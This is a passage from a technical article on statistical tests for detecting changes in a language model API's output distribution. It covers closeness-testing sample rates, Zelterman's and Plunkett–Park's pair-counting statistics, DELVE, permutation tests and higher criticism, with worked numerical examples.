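Canonne and Sun (2022) give a simpler proof for a related statistic, with explicit constants that they did not try to minimize.

### Why no test can do better

If all the categories were equally likely, √k/ε² samples would be enough even with many categories. The k^(2/3) term comes from distributions that mix common categories with rare ones. Batu and colleagues described a pair of such distributions, but their first proof was incomplete, and Paul Valiant later completed it.

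In an example with a million categories, both versions of a model give one of 10,000 equally likely stock answers half of the time. The rest of the time, the old version gives one of 250,000 rare answers, and the new version gives one of 250,000 different ones. The L1 distance between the two distributions is 1, half of the maximum.

Two batches of 2,000 responses will have about 100 matching pairs across them among the stock answers, give or take 11. The rare answers will add about four more if the model hasn't changed and none if it has, a difference that is hard to distinguish from the random variation in the stock matches. Even four matches would be informative if a monitor knew which answers were stock and could ignore them. But a given stock answer turns up only about 0.1 times on average in a batch of 2,000, so an answer seen once in each batch could be of either kind.

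The change starts to become detectable with larger batches. With 20,000 responses in each, the rare answers account for either 400 matching pairs or none, while the number of matching pairs among the stock answers varies by about 170.

To find the dependence on ε, Chan and colleagues gave the rare answers a smaller share of the total. A smaller change then leaves fewer informative matches and more stock answers that obscure them. Their proof shows that every test needs batches that grow at least as fast as the rate above, so a better statistic could only improve the constant. The √k term is unavoidable even in the simpler problem where one of the two distributions is already known to be uniform.

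### Real distributions can be much easier

The rate gives the batch size needed for the hardest pair of distributions over k categories. If each distinct 250-token text is its own category, k is about 10¹²⁷⁷, and the required batch is larger than anyone could collect. But a model may give nearly all its probability to a few answers, in which case k has little effect on the batch size needed.

*Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions* (Lam-Weil, Carpentier and Sriperumbudur, 2019) derives, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest detectable change for a given distribution. If the candidates for a model's first token have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the formula gives a batch size proportional to 2.2/ε², whether the vocabulary has 100 tokens or 128,256. This is the same as for about five equally likely categories.

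In a more extreme example from Lam-Weil and colleagues, two answers share nearly all the probability, and an enormous number of rare answers share a small remainder h. For batches of n = 1,000, the example has a trillion rare answers. The worst-case formula is useless here because it puts the smallest detectable distance far above 2, the maximum possible. The true limit is about 1/√n + h, or about 0.04 if the rare answers make up 1% of responses. A test can reach this limit by comparing the two common answers and mostly ignoring the rest.

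The test by Lam-Weil and colleagues combines four simpler ones and doesn't require knowing the distribution in advance. One of the four looks for single categories that have changed a lot, and another compares the total share of the rare categories. The categories in between need the most data, because they are too rare to estimate one at a time but together make up a substantial share of responses. They prove that these categories can make it harder to compare two unknown distributions than to compare one with a known reference.

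Using a less demanding test can also reduce the batch size needed. *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) describes total variation as a very strict measure and proposes testing whether two distributions differ in entropy, a measure of how varied their outcomes are. This test could detect that a model's answers had become more repetitive, but it would miss a switch from one set of answers to another equally varied set. By contrast, a test that must ignore small L1 distances needs larger batches, with a size that grows almost in proportion to k.

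### When the reference batch is larger

A monitor collects the reference batch once but needs a new batch for every check, so it makes sense to collect more for the reference. Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, worked out how much this saves. If the reference batch has N responses, at least as many as the equal-batch rate requires, the new batch has to grow as

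n ∝ max( k/(√N ε²), √k/ε² )

For a million categories and ε = 0.5, with constants omitted as before:

| Reference batch | New batch |
|---|---|
| 25,200 | 25,200 |
| 100,000 | 12,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 |

Halving the new batch takes a reference batch four times as large. Beyond a million responses there is no further saving, because at 4,000 the new batch has reached the size it would need if the old distribution were known exactly. The savings are smaller for smaller changes. With 128,256 categories and ε = 0.1, even an unlimited reference batch only reduces the new batch from 54,800 to 35,800. (Bhattacharya and Valiant proved their result only for fairly large ε, and Diakonikolas and Kane extended it to all values.)

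Bhattacharya and Valiant say their theorems involve "unwieldy constant factors", but they also tested a version of Z, reweighted for unequal batches, on real text. They compared the words that followed 1,000 occurrences of one word in Google's collection of digitised books with the words that followed between 50 and 1,000 occurrences of another. The statistic clearly separated pairs of different words, such as "wolf" and "fox", from pairs of samples of the same word.

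The total variation distance between the observed frequencies did much worse than Z. One comparison used only the 100 most common words that follow "fox". Over much of the range of batch sizes, the observed distance between "wolf" and this shortened list was no larger than the distance between two samples of "wolf", but Z still distinguished the two. These batches are far smaller than the theorems would suggest, but the proofs use distributions designed to make tests fail, and real word frequencies aren't designed that way.

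A monitor sometimes needs to determine whether an API is serving version A or version B, and has reference responses from both. Kumar, Pote and Scarlett (2026), in *Asymmetric Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing*, show that using the second reference batch can greatly reduce the number of responses needed from the API. Suppose there are a million categories and the versions are far apart. With a million responses from A and about 32,000 from B, the test needs on the order of 32 responses from the API, compared with 1,000 when using A alone. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the logarithmic factors can be large with a million categories. The method also assumes that the API is serving either A or B.

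### Fewer mistakes and consistent verdicts

A test that is wrong one time in three is too unreliable for routine monitoring. Checking 189 endpoints every hour, as in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requires 4,536 comparisons a day. A false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 227 false alarms a day, while a rate of one in a million would produce about one every seven months.

The simplest way to make errors rarer is to run the test on many separate batches and go with the majority. If each run is wrong one time in three, it takes about 190 runs to bring the error probability of the majority below one in a million. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, found that this is more than necessary. If both kinds of error may have probability at most δ, and L = ln(1/δ), the best possible rate is

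n ∝ k^(2/3) L^(1/3)/ε^(4/3) + (√k L^(1/2) + L)/ε²

Going from one in three to one in a million multiplies L by 12.6. The rate therefore rises only 2.3-fold when the k^(2/3) term is largest, or 3.5-fold when the √k term is, though the omitted constants could change those figures somewhat. (On very short lists, where L exceeds k, the increase is steeper.)

Diakonikolas and colleagues' statistic uses two sets of responses from each version and compares the differences between versions with the differences within each version. A single response can't change the statistic by much, which makes extreme values very unlikely. They conjecture that Z would work as well, but they couldn't prove it.

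Even a test with very low error rates can give different verdicts when someone repeats it, because the error rates apply only when the distributions are equal or at least ε apart. If the true distance is in between, the statistic may fall close to the threshold, and two people who test the same pair of models with fresh responses may get different verdicts. A replicable test gives the same verdict both times with probability at least 1 − ρ, whatever the distributions are.

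*Replicable Distribution Testing* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (Aamand, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) work out how much data this requires. Each paper's method draws the threshold at random and uses it for both runs. For any fixed threshold, some pair of distributions has a statistic that tends to fall right beside it. A random threshold is unlikely to land near the statistic for any given pair, provided the batches are large enough to keep the statistic steady. Aamand and colleagues prove that any replicable test can be put in this form without using more data.

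The required batch size grows as

n ∝ k^(2/3)/(ε^(4/3) ρ^(2/3)) + √k/(ε²ρ) + 1/(ε²ρ²)

and both papers prove lower bounds that match this up to logarithmic factors. With 128,256 categories, ε = 0.1 and 90% agreement between runs, the largest term is about 358,000, compared with 54,800 for an ordinary test. An earlier general-purpose method would have multiplied the batch by 100. A customer and a provider who expect to argue about whether a model has changed could agree on a random threshold beforehand. That would make their verdicts consistent, though for changes smaller than ε it wouldn't make them right.

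### When only some requests are affected

The examples so far assume that the new version answers every request. If a faulty version at distance ε from the normal one answers only a share w of requests, as in the Anthropic routing incident, the batch as a whole is at distance wε from normal. Replacing ε with wε in the rate multiplies the k^(2/3) term by w^(−4/3) and the √k term by w^(−2).

For w = 0.16, the share in the worst hour of that incident, those factors are about 12 and 39. For the 0.8% of requests affected in early August, they are 625 and 15,625. A smaller distance also makes it more likely that the √k term is the larger one, so the actual increase can fall between the two factors. The table shows the rate for a faulty version at an L1 distance of 0.5, again without constants:

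| Categories | All requests affected | 16% affected | 0.8% affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 221 | 88,400 |
| 1,000 | 252 | 4,940 | 2.0 million |
| 128,256 | 6,410 | 73,800 | 22 million |
| 1,000,000 | 25,200 | 290,000 | 63 million |

With 1,000 categories, the increase at a distance of 16% is about 20-fold, because the √k term overtakes the k^(2/3) term as the distance shrinks. With a million categories, the k^(2/3) term is still larger at 16%, and the increase is 12-fold. At 0.8%, the √k term is larger with a million categories too.

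A provider can avoid much of this increase in batch size by recording which server produced each response and testing the servers separately. If one group of servers is faulty and handles 16% of the traffic, the provider has to collect about 6 times the size of a full batch (1/0.16) to get one full batch from that group. Every response in that batch comes from the faulty version, so the distance doesn't shrink. A customer who sees only the API's replies can't separate them by server and has to collect 12 to 39 times the size of a full batch.

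## Test statistics with a normal distribution for tables of small counts

A permutation test gives a valid p-value for any sparse table, but very small p-values take a lot of computing. To report changes at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a monitor has to reshuffle the labels at least a million times for each comparison. If a statistic follows the normal distribution when the model hasn't changed, one calculation gives the p-value without reshuffling. The same calculation gives the test's power in advance, which helps in choosing a batch size.

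### Why Pearson's approximation fails

Agresti and Yang (1987) warn that the chi-square distribution can be a poor approximation to the distribution of Pearson's χ² in sparse tables, even when the total number of observations is large.

Suppose two batches of 1,000 responses contain 1,900 different answers, of which 1,800 appear once and 100 appear twice. An answer that appears once adds 1 to χ² whichever batch it is in. An answer that appears twice adds 2 if both copies are in the same batch and 0 if they are in different batches. Only the 100 repeated answers make χ² vary, so its standard deviation is about 10, compared with 62 for the chi-square distribution for a table of this length. χ² is largest when every repeated answer has both copies in the same batch, which would happen by chance about once in 10³⁰ comparisons. Even then, χ² would be 2,000 and the p-value 0.052, so no table with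 these totals can reach the 5% level.

When the batches differ in size, the test can instead raise too many false alarms. If the reference batch is ten times as large as the new one, an answer that appears once adds 10 to χ² if it is in the new batch and only 0.1 if it is in the reference batch. In a long table where half the answers appear once and half appear 20 times, a test with a nominal (intended) false-alarm rate of 5% raises a false alarm about 13% of the time. Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2011), in *χ2 and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance*, describe a more extreme version of this problem in tests against a known list of probabilities, where Pearson's formula can divide by nearly zero.

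### Zelterman's correction

In 1987 Zelterman proposed a corrected statistic, which subtracts the observed count from the squared difference in each cell:

Σ ((observed − expected)² − observed) / expected

An answer that appears once now contributes −1 whichever batch it is in, even if the batches differ in size. Zelterman also derived the mean and variance of this sum for tables with the same totals, so one can standardise it and compare it with the normal distribution.

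When the batches are the same size, the correction only subtracts a constant from χ², so all the benefit comes from using the right mean and variance. Suppose 65 of the 100 repeated answers in the example have both copies in the same batch. The corrected statistic is then 3 standard deviations above its mean, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. The chi-square distribution gives a p-value of 0.30 for the same table.

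The correction removes self-pairs, as Kim (2018) explains in *Multinomial Goodness-of-Fit Based on U-Statistics*. Pearson's statistic for testing one batch against a known list is a sum over all pairs of responses, including each response paired with itself. These self-pairs carry no information about matches, but they can hide a change. Kim simulated 800 responses over 4,000 categories, with reference probabilities proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and changed probabilities proportional to the fifth powers of those numbers. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.38, yet the average of χ² falls from 3,999 to about 3,040, because fewer responses land in the rare categories that Pearson's formula weights most heavily. A test that rejects for large values of χ² is therefore less likely to detect this change than to raise a false alarm when nothing has changed.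 The test has good power once the self-pairs are removed.

According to Plunkett and Park, Zelterman's argument for a normal distribution requires that the batch size and the number of categories k grow at the same rate, and that every probability stay within fixed multiples of 1/k. The probabilities of a model's first token vary far more than this, since "I" may have a probability of 0.5 while most of the vocabulary has almost none. Balakrishnan and Wasserman object to imposing such conditions at all, because the conditions generally can't be checked from the data and exclude many cases in which a good test would have high power.

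Dividing by the expected count still gives rare categories a lot of weight. Kim cites an example from Haberman in which the power of Zelterman's test is lower than its false-alarm rate. For batches of different sizes, the corrected statistic is equivalent to the reweighted version of Z that Bhattacharya and Valiant used on digitised books. In Balakrishnan and Wasserman's simulations with 400 categories and 200 responses in the new batch, that statistic could perform worse when the reference batch grew from 200 responses to 2,000.

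### Counting matching pairs without weights

Plunkett and Park leave out the division. Their statistic estimates the squared Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities and divides the total, not each term, by a measure of chance variation. With n responses in the reference batch, m in the new one, and counts x and y for each category, the estimate is

D = Σ [ (x/n − y/m)² − x/n² − y/m² ]

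The first term alone would be too large on average, because observed frequencies differ by chance. The frequency x/n has a variance of about p/n, which x/n² estimates, and y/m² does the same for y/m. If two batches of 1,000 contain 2,000 different answers, the observed squared distance is 0.002, and the two correction terms reduce it to zero.

When the model hasn't changed, D has a variance of 2 Σ (p/n + q/m)². Plunkett and Park estimate this from the counts as well:

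σ̂² = Σ [ 2x(x − 1)/n⁴ + 2y(y − 1)/m⁴ + 4xy/(n²m²) ]

The test statistic is T = D/σ̂. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test reports a change if T is above 1.645. The test is one-sided because a change makes D larger.

For batches of equal size, all of this reduces to counting pairs. A category with counts x and y has x(x − 1)/2 + y(y − 1)/2 matching pairs within batches and xy across them. If W is the total number of pairs within batches and A is the total number across, D is 2(W − A)/n² and σ̂ is 2√(W + A)/n², so

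T = (W − A) / √(W + A)

With 70 pairs within batches and 40 across, T = 30/√110 ≈ 2.86, and the p-value is about 0.002. The formula has the same form as McNemar's test for prompts that change label. It treats each matching pair as an independent toss of a fair coin, which is about right if most repeated answers appear only twice, but an answer that appears many times produces pairs that depend on one another.

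Plunkett and Park prove that T approaches a normal distribution under conditions on how the batches and the lists grow:

1. Both batches grow, and neither becomes a negligible share of the total.
2. The most common category's share of the matching pairs, max pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ², shrinks to zero, and likewise for q.
3. The total number of responses times Σ (pᵢ + qᵢ)² stays above some positive number, so that matches don't become too rare.
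4. The change is small enough, relative to chance variation, that the power doesn't simply go to 100%.

The fourth condition matters only for the power formula. Unlike Zelterman's, these conditions allow probabilities of very different sizes, but the second is stricter than it looks. If a list has probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, its top category accounts for about 61% of the matching pairs, however long the list is. Plunkett and Park nevertheless say that such a list can meet all four conditions. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow these proportions.

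If the conditions hold, the power at a false-alarm rate of 5% is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

1.645 − Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / σ

where σ² is the true variance above. For equal batches, 80% power takes about 7.0 × √s / Δ responses in each. Here Δ is the squared distance, and s is the probability that two responses match if both come from an even mix of the two versions.

In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely categories, s is 0.001 and Δ is 0.00016. The formula gives about 1,400 responses per batch, close to the 1,500 needed for Z. In the example with 10,000 stock answers, it gives about 17,800, because matches among those answers account for nearly all of s.

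Plunkett and Park compared T with Zelterman's test in simulations with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. When nothing had changed, T's actual rate was between 3.7% and 6.5% in their main comparisons, which used up to 100,000 categories. The power depended heavily on the kind of change:

| Change | Categories | Responses per batch | Power of T | Power of Zelterman's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 categories vanish and one other takes all their probability | 1,000 | 500 | 78% | 19% |
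| The 1st and 5th most common categories swap | 10,000 | 40,000 | 99.6% | 11% |
| The 1st and 500th most common categories swap | 10,000 | 2,500 | 39% | 11% |
| 300 categories vanish and all the others share their probability | 1,000 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 50 categories vanish and all the others share their probability | 1,000 | 4,000 | 74% | 98% |

T does better when a common category changes a lot, because squaring emphasises large differences. Similarly, *Locally sharp goodness-of-fit testing in sup norm for high-dimensional counts* (2024) notes that in tests against a known list with many categories, Pearson's test doesn't achieve the best rate for differences in Euclidean distance. Plunkett and Park describe Zelterman's advantage in the other cases as slight, but in the last row it is 24 percentage points. T is the better choice for a monitor meant to detect a new stock phrase, while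 Zelterman's statistic may work better for detecting the loss of many rare answers.

### Responses with different word probabilities

Plunkett and Park also tried their test on words from two online discussion groups, one about baseball and one about medicine, with 594 posts from each. Every test they used gave a p-value of almost zero. They treated all the words in a group as draws from a single distribution, although posts in the same group can have different vocabularies, such as a post about a drug and a post about a broken leg.

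Cai and colleagues drop this assumption in a test that they call DELVE. It gives each document its own length and its own list of word probabilities. For a monitor, a document is a response and the categories are words. DELVE compares the average list of each batch, giving longer responses more weight. If the averages are equal there is nothing to report, however much the responses within a batch differ from one another. (The averages are for the particular responses collected, so random variation in what a model chooses to write about needs separate treatment.)

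Let n and m now be the total numbers of words in the two batches, and let η̂ and θ̂ be the observed word frequencies. DELVE starts from

nm/(n + m) × [ Σ (η̂ⱼ − θ̂ⱼ)² − B ]

where B is an estimate of the part due to chance. A response of N words in which word j appears X times contributes Σ X(N − X)/(N − 1) to B, divided by n² if it is in the reference batch and by m² if it is in the new one. DELVE then divides the result by an estimate of its standard deviation. If both batches have the same number of words, this comes to (W − A)/√(W + A) again, with a small adjustment for matches inside a single response.

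The correction B is much larger than the changes it helps detect. Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 equally common words, half of which become 20% more common and half 20% less common. With 20,000 words in each batch, this change adds 0.04 to the statistic, nearly three times its standard deviation of 0.014. Without B, chance would add about 1. The exact amount is 1 minus the average probability that two words drawn from the same response's list match, so it can vary slightly. If individual responses became more repetitive and that average rose from near zero to 0.04, chance would add 0.04 less, which would cancel the increase from the change in word frequencies. DELVE avoids this by estimating the contribution of chance from each response's own word counts.

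Cai and colleagues prove that when the averages are equal, the statistic approaches a standard normal distribution whatever the individual responses' lists are. The proof requires at least two words in every response, no word with a probability close to 1 in any response, and many matching pairs spread over many words. Plunkett and Park's earlier test for two groups already had such a convenient distribution, although Cai and colleagues say that no earlier test did. Cai and colleagues' advance is to allow responses with different lists and any number of groups.

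They also find the detection boundary. For two batches it depends on the ratio

Σ (ηⱼ − θⱼ)² / [ (1/n + 1/m) × max(‖η‖, ‖θ‖) ]

where η and θ are the true average lists and ‖η‖ is the square root of Σ ηⱼ². As this ratio grows without limit, DELVE's power approaches 100%. A matching lower bound shows that when the corresponding ratio shrinks to zero, no test can do better than guessing in the worst case. The false-alarm rate and the probability of missing a change then add up to 1, as they would for a test that ignored the data.

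Because of the 1/n + 1/m, the smaller batch limits what DELVE can detect, and enlarging the larger one soon stops helping. If k words are equally common and a change at L1 distance ε is spread evenly over them, the batches must grow faster than √k/ε² to cross the boundary, and √k/ε² is one of the two terms in the rate for closeness tests. The boundary is derived without assuming anything about how many words change, and tests such as higher criticism can do better when very few do.

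In simulations by Cai and colleagues, DELVE's distribution was close to normal with five groups, a vocabulary of 100 words and 50 documents of 10 to 20 words each. The fit was slightly worse with 50 groups and a vocabulary of 300 words. DELVE's false-alarm rate was at or below the nominal 5% in all three settings they tried. Very large values of the statistic can produce implausibly small p-values on real text, so a variant, DELVE+, reduces them. DELVE+ had much more power than the classical likelihood-ratio test with a vocabulary of 200 words, and similar power with 10.

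Cai and colleagues applied DELVE+ to abstracts published in four statistics journals between 2003 and 2012. Treating each abstract as its own group, they tested whether all of an author's abstracts had the same word probabilities. The scores had a mean of 4.52 and a standard deviation of 2.94, whereas the mean should be about 0 if each author's abstracts had the same word probabilities. The most prolific author, with 82 papers, scored above 20. Cai and colleagues interpret the higher scores of prolific authors as a sign that senior authors write more diverse abstracts. But the score measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, which also depends on the number of abstracts. By their formula, the score grows with the square root of that number, so an author with four times as many equally diverse abstracts should score about twice as high.

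Comparing years was more informative. The prolific author's abstracts from 2004 and 2005 stood out from those of other years because, as the papers showed, the author had been working on bandwidth selection, a problem in curve estimation.

The second dataset had 1,924,471 Amazon reviews of 143,007 films and other video products. For the 500 most reviewed titles, the scores for differences among a title's reviews had a mean of 19.97 and a standard deviation of 5.07. Among the 20 most reviewed, the horror film *Prometheus* had the most varied reviews and the comedian Jeff Dunham's shows had the least varied. Cai and colleagues also compared reviews by star rating. For *Twilight Saga: Eclipse*, the wording fell into three clusters (1–2 stars, 3–4 stars and 5 stars), while *Night of the Living Dead* had two (1–2 and 3–5 stars). The three films they examined this way had similar star rating distributions,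 so the ratings alone wouldn't have revealed these patterns.

Before running the tests, they removed very common words such as "the" and "for". This makes the normal approximation more reliable, because otherwise a few words would account for a large share of the matching pairs. A monitor who does the same to a model's responses will miss changes in how the model uses those words.

### When one answer dominates

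Suppose a model gives the same stock answer to 5% of prompts and almost all its other answers are unique. In two batches of 1,000 answers, the stock answer appears about 100 times, which makes about 4,950 matching pairs. Nearly all matching pairs therefore come from this one category, which violates Plunkett and Park's second condition. It also violates DELVE's requirement that matches be spread over many categories, even though the category's probability, 5%, is far below 1.

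Let x and y be the stock answer's counts in the two batches. The number of pairs within batches minus the number across is ((x − y)² − x − y)/2, and the total number of pairs is about (x + y)²/2. So

T ≈ [ (x − y)²/(x + y) − 1 ] / √2

If the model hasn't changed, x − y is approximately normal with mean zero and a variance of 0.95 times x + y. The factor is 0.95 because the stock answer makes up 5% of responses. This means that T is approximately (0.95g² − 1)/√2, where g is a standard normal variable and g² has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. That distribution has a long right tail. T exceeds 1.645 whenever g² exceeds 3.50, which happens 6.1% of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows:

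| Nominal false-alarm rate | Normal cut-off for T | Actual false-alarm rate | Correct cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 6.1% | 1.87 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.4% | 3.75 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.7% | 6.57 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 0.44% | 15.4 |

The error is minor at a 5% threshold but very large at the strict thresholds that routine monitoring needs. If all 189 endpoints in the earlier hourly-check example behaved like this model, a nominal false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 20 false alarms a day instead of one every seven months. Larger batches don't help, because they barely change the stock answer's share of the matching pairs. DELVE has nearly the same false-alarm rates as T here.

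The error is smaller when the most common answer is less dominant. If that answer supplies 10% of the matching pairs and the rest are spread over many answers, a nominal rate of 0.1% becomes about 0.2%. This share is therefore worth checking before relying on the normal distribution. Plunkett and Park's simulations don't show how large the error can get, because the top category in their uneven lists supplied at most about 10% of the pairs.

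The normal distribution can also greatly exaggerate the evidence for a real change. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 responses in the new batch are identical and every other response in both batches is unique. The 20 copies form 190 matching pairs, all within the new batch, so T is about 13.8 and the normal p-value is about 10⁻⁴³. The permutation test gives a p-value of about two in a million, which is roughly the probability that all 20 copies land in the same batch. DELVE+ reduces the score only to about 11.9.

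The normal approximation is also inaccurate when there are very few matching pairs. If five answers appear twice and all five pairs are within batches, T is 2.24 and the normal p-value is 0.013, but the chance of five heads in five fair coin flips is 3.1%. In *Minimax optimality of permutation tests*, Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) simulated a similar statistic for two batches of 100 responses from 5, 100 and 10,000 equally likely categories. The shape of the statistic's distribution differed greatly across the three cases. With 10,000 categories, there are only about two matching pairs on average.

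A permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the nominal level in all these cases, provided the labels are interchangeable when nothing has changed. It recomputes the statistic for the table at hand, so it gives a cut-off near 1.87 in the stock-answer example even if nobody knows about the stock answer. Reshuffling doesn't change the total number of matching pairs, so for equal batches only the matching pairs within batches need recounting. If the categories are words, the monitor should reshuffle whole responses, because words from the same response are not independent.

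Balakrishnan and Wasserman noted in 2017 that nobody knew whether tests with permutation cut-offs were still optimal. Kim and colleagues later proved that they are, up to constant factors, for the unweighted pair-counting statistic. They proved the same for Chan and colleagues' Z, assuming the batch sizes vary slightly at random.

The remaining drawback of reshuffling is the computing time it takes at very strict thresholds. A monitor can avoid most of this by calculating T first and reshuffling only when T is high. Another option is to test the dominant answer separately, in the same way as a refusal rate, and apply T to the remaining responses. The two tests should then split the allowed false-alarm rate, and the monitor should choose the dominant answer from the pooled counts before checking which batch its copies came from.

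## Changes confined to a few categories

A change in a model's outputs can be confined to a few words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. OpenAI counted these two words because a safety researcher had come across them and asked to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics.

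Knowing which words to count makes a change much easier to detect. Suppose "goblin" appears 20 times in a reference batch and 55 times in a new batch of the same size. If the model hasn't changed, a split that uneven has a probability of about 1 in 15,000. But a monitor who checks 10,000 words without choosing one in advance will find a split that unlikely about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed. With batches twice as large and counts of 40 and 110, the probability falls to about 1 in 100 million, so the monitor can detect the change in "goblin" without choosing the word in advance.

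### Why a sum hides the change

Pearson's chi-square and the pair-counting statistics add up contributions from every category, including the random variation in those that haven't changed. Suppose a model uses 10,000 words equally often, about 100 times each per batch, and the count for one word doubles to 200. That adds about 33 to χ². But with no change, χ² averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of 141, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the doubling only 8% of the time.

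Tested separately, the same word has a p-value of about 8 in a billion. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by the number of words tested, 10,000, and the result is still below 1 in 10,000. A test that relies only on the category with the strongest evidence is called a maximum-type test.

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, compare the two approaches in a simplified model with one normally distributed measurement per category. If one of N categories has changed, a sum needs a shift of about N^(1/4) standard errors to detect it, and a maximum needs about √(2 ln N). For 10,000 categories these are 10 and 4.3 standard errors, and for Llama 3's 128,256 tokens they are 19 and 4.9. (A sum can still work well if the changed category is so common that it dominates the statistic, as in Plunkett and Park's swaps of the most common categories.)

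Maximum-type tests have the opposite weakness. Forty fairly small p-values can together be strong evidence even if none is convincing alone, but a maximum-type test uses only the smallest one.

### Higher criticism, step by step

Higher criticism counts the small p-values. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace the name to a story the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed measuring the excess over chance in standard errors and treating 2 or more as significant, which in this case would require at least 20 significant results.

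Tukey's version uses only the 5% level. Donoho and Jin compute the excess at every level up to some limit and take the largest. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, apply this to two batches of counts as follows:

1. For each category, calculate an exact binomial p-value. If the category appears x times in one batch and y times in the other, this is the probability that x + y tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly. For batches of different sizes, the coin is weighted to match.
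2. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest, and call the i-th smallest πᵢ.
3. For each i, compare the share of p-values at or below πᵢ, which is i/N, with the share that chance would produce, which is πᵢ itself:

   HCᵢ = √N × (i/N − πᵢ) / √(πᵢ(1 − πᵢ))

4. Take the largest HCᵢ among the smallest p-values, often the lowest 5% or 10% of them.

In this example, eight words each appear 20 times across two equal batches. With so few words, the maximum is taken over the lower half of the list.

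| Rank i | Uses (reference, new) | p-value | i/N | HCᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 16 | 0.012 | 0.125 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 5, 15 | 0.041 | 0.250 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 15, 5 | 0.041 | 0.375 | 4.74 |
| 4 | 7, 13 | 0.263 | 0.500 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 12, 8 | 0.503 | 0.625 | not used |
| 6 | 8, 12 | 0.503 | 0.750 | not used |
| 7 | 9, 11 | 0.824 | 0.875 | not used |
| 8 | 10, 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | not used |

The maximum is 4.74, at the third word. If nothing had changed, a value that high would come up about 2.5% of the time. The smallest p-value alone is less convincing, because the probability that at least one of the eight words splits 4 to 16 or more unevenly by chance is 9%. Pearson's chi-square gives the strongest evidence here, with a p-value below 0.01, because a change in three of eight words isn't sparse.

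About four-fifths of the false alarms at this cut-off would come from a single very small p-value, because a tiny πᵢ makes the denominator tiny. Kipnis (2019) therefore replaces πᵢ with i/N in the denominator in *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution*, and for small samples follows Donoho and Jin's suggestion to leave out the most extreme p-values. Donoho and Kipnis set the cut-off by simulating tables from an unchanged distribution. A monitor who doesn't know that distribution can reshuffle the batch labels instead.

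### How rare and how weak a change can be

To work out what higher criticism can detect, Donoho and Kipnis use a "rare and weak" model with two parameters. The rarity β sets the average number of altered categories, which is N^(1−β) out of N, or about 16 when N = 10,000 and β = 0.7. The strength r sets how much each altered category changes. The square root of its probability goes up or down by √(r ln N / 2n), where n is the batch size. For a common category, this is a shift of about √(r ln N) standard errors. With N = 10,000 and r = 0.4, a word that appeared 100 times per batch would appear about 129 times if it became more common.

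As N and n grow, there is a sharp boundary between changes that higher criticism almost always detects and changes that it can't distinguish from chance. If every category has a high count, meaning far more than ln N (about 9 for 10,000 categories), the test succeeds when

r > 2(β − 1/2) for β between 1/2 and 3/4

r > 2(1 − √(1 − β))² for β above 3/4

A test based on the smallest p-value follows the second formula throughout, so it is as good as higher criticism when β is at least 3/4. If β is below 1/2, higher criticism detects a change of any fixed strength r in the long run.

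In a table of low counts, where most categories are nearly empty, the boundary is higher:

r > 2(1 + √2)(β − 1/2) for β between 1/2 and about 0.92

Above 0.92 it rises more steeply. The table gives the smallest detectable r for 10,000 categories:

| β | Altered categories | Higher criticism, high counts | Smallest p-value, high counts | Higher criticism, low counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
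| 0.7 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 2 or 3 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.93 |

When counts are low, only increases can be detected, because a category that almost never appeared can't become noticeably rarer. For β = 0.7, the boundary corresponds to about 16 phrases going from almost no appearances to an average of 4.4 per batch.

The advantage over the smallest p-value arises because, with high counts and r below 1/2, the most informative p-values are around N^(−2r). For r = 0.4 and N = 10,000, that is about 0.0006, and about six in 10,000 unchanged categories would have p-values that small by chance. The evidence of a change is a slight excess over those six.

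These boundaries hold in the limit of very many categories, and they are far too optimistic for 10,000. If 16 common words change at r = 0.4, a test on the smallest p-value with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the change only 11% of the time. Reaching 80% power requires r of about 1.1, which would raise a word's count from 100 to about 151. Donoho and Kipnis found that simulations with 100,000 categories agreed with their curves, but they placed the simulated boundary where power first became measurably higher than the false-alarm rate, a much weaker standard than 80% power.

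For high counts, no other test based on the same p-values has a better boundary. Donoho and Kipnis know of no such result for low counts and suspect that a better method exists when the expected count per category is far below 1.

A larger reference batch helps most with rare phrases. In the extreme case where the old probabilities are known exactly, the boundary for high counts is half as high, and the boundary for low counts disappears, so any r above zero is enough. If a phrase appears five times in a new batch of 1,000 responses and never in a reference batch of 1,000, its p-value is 0.06. If the reference batch has 100,000 responses and the phrase still never appears in it, the p-value is about one in 10 billion.

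### Batches that are too small for any test

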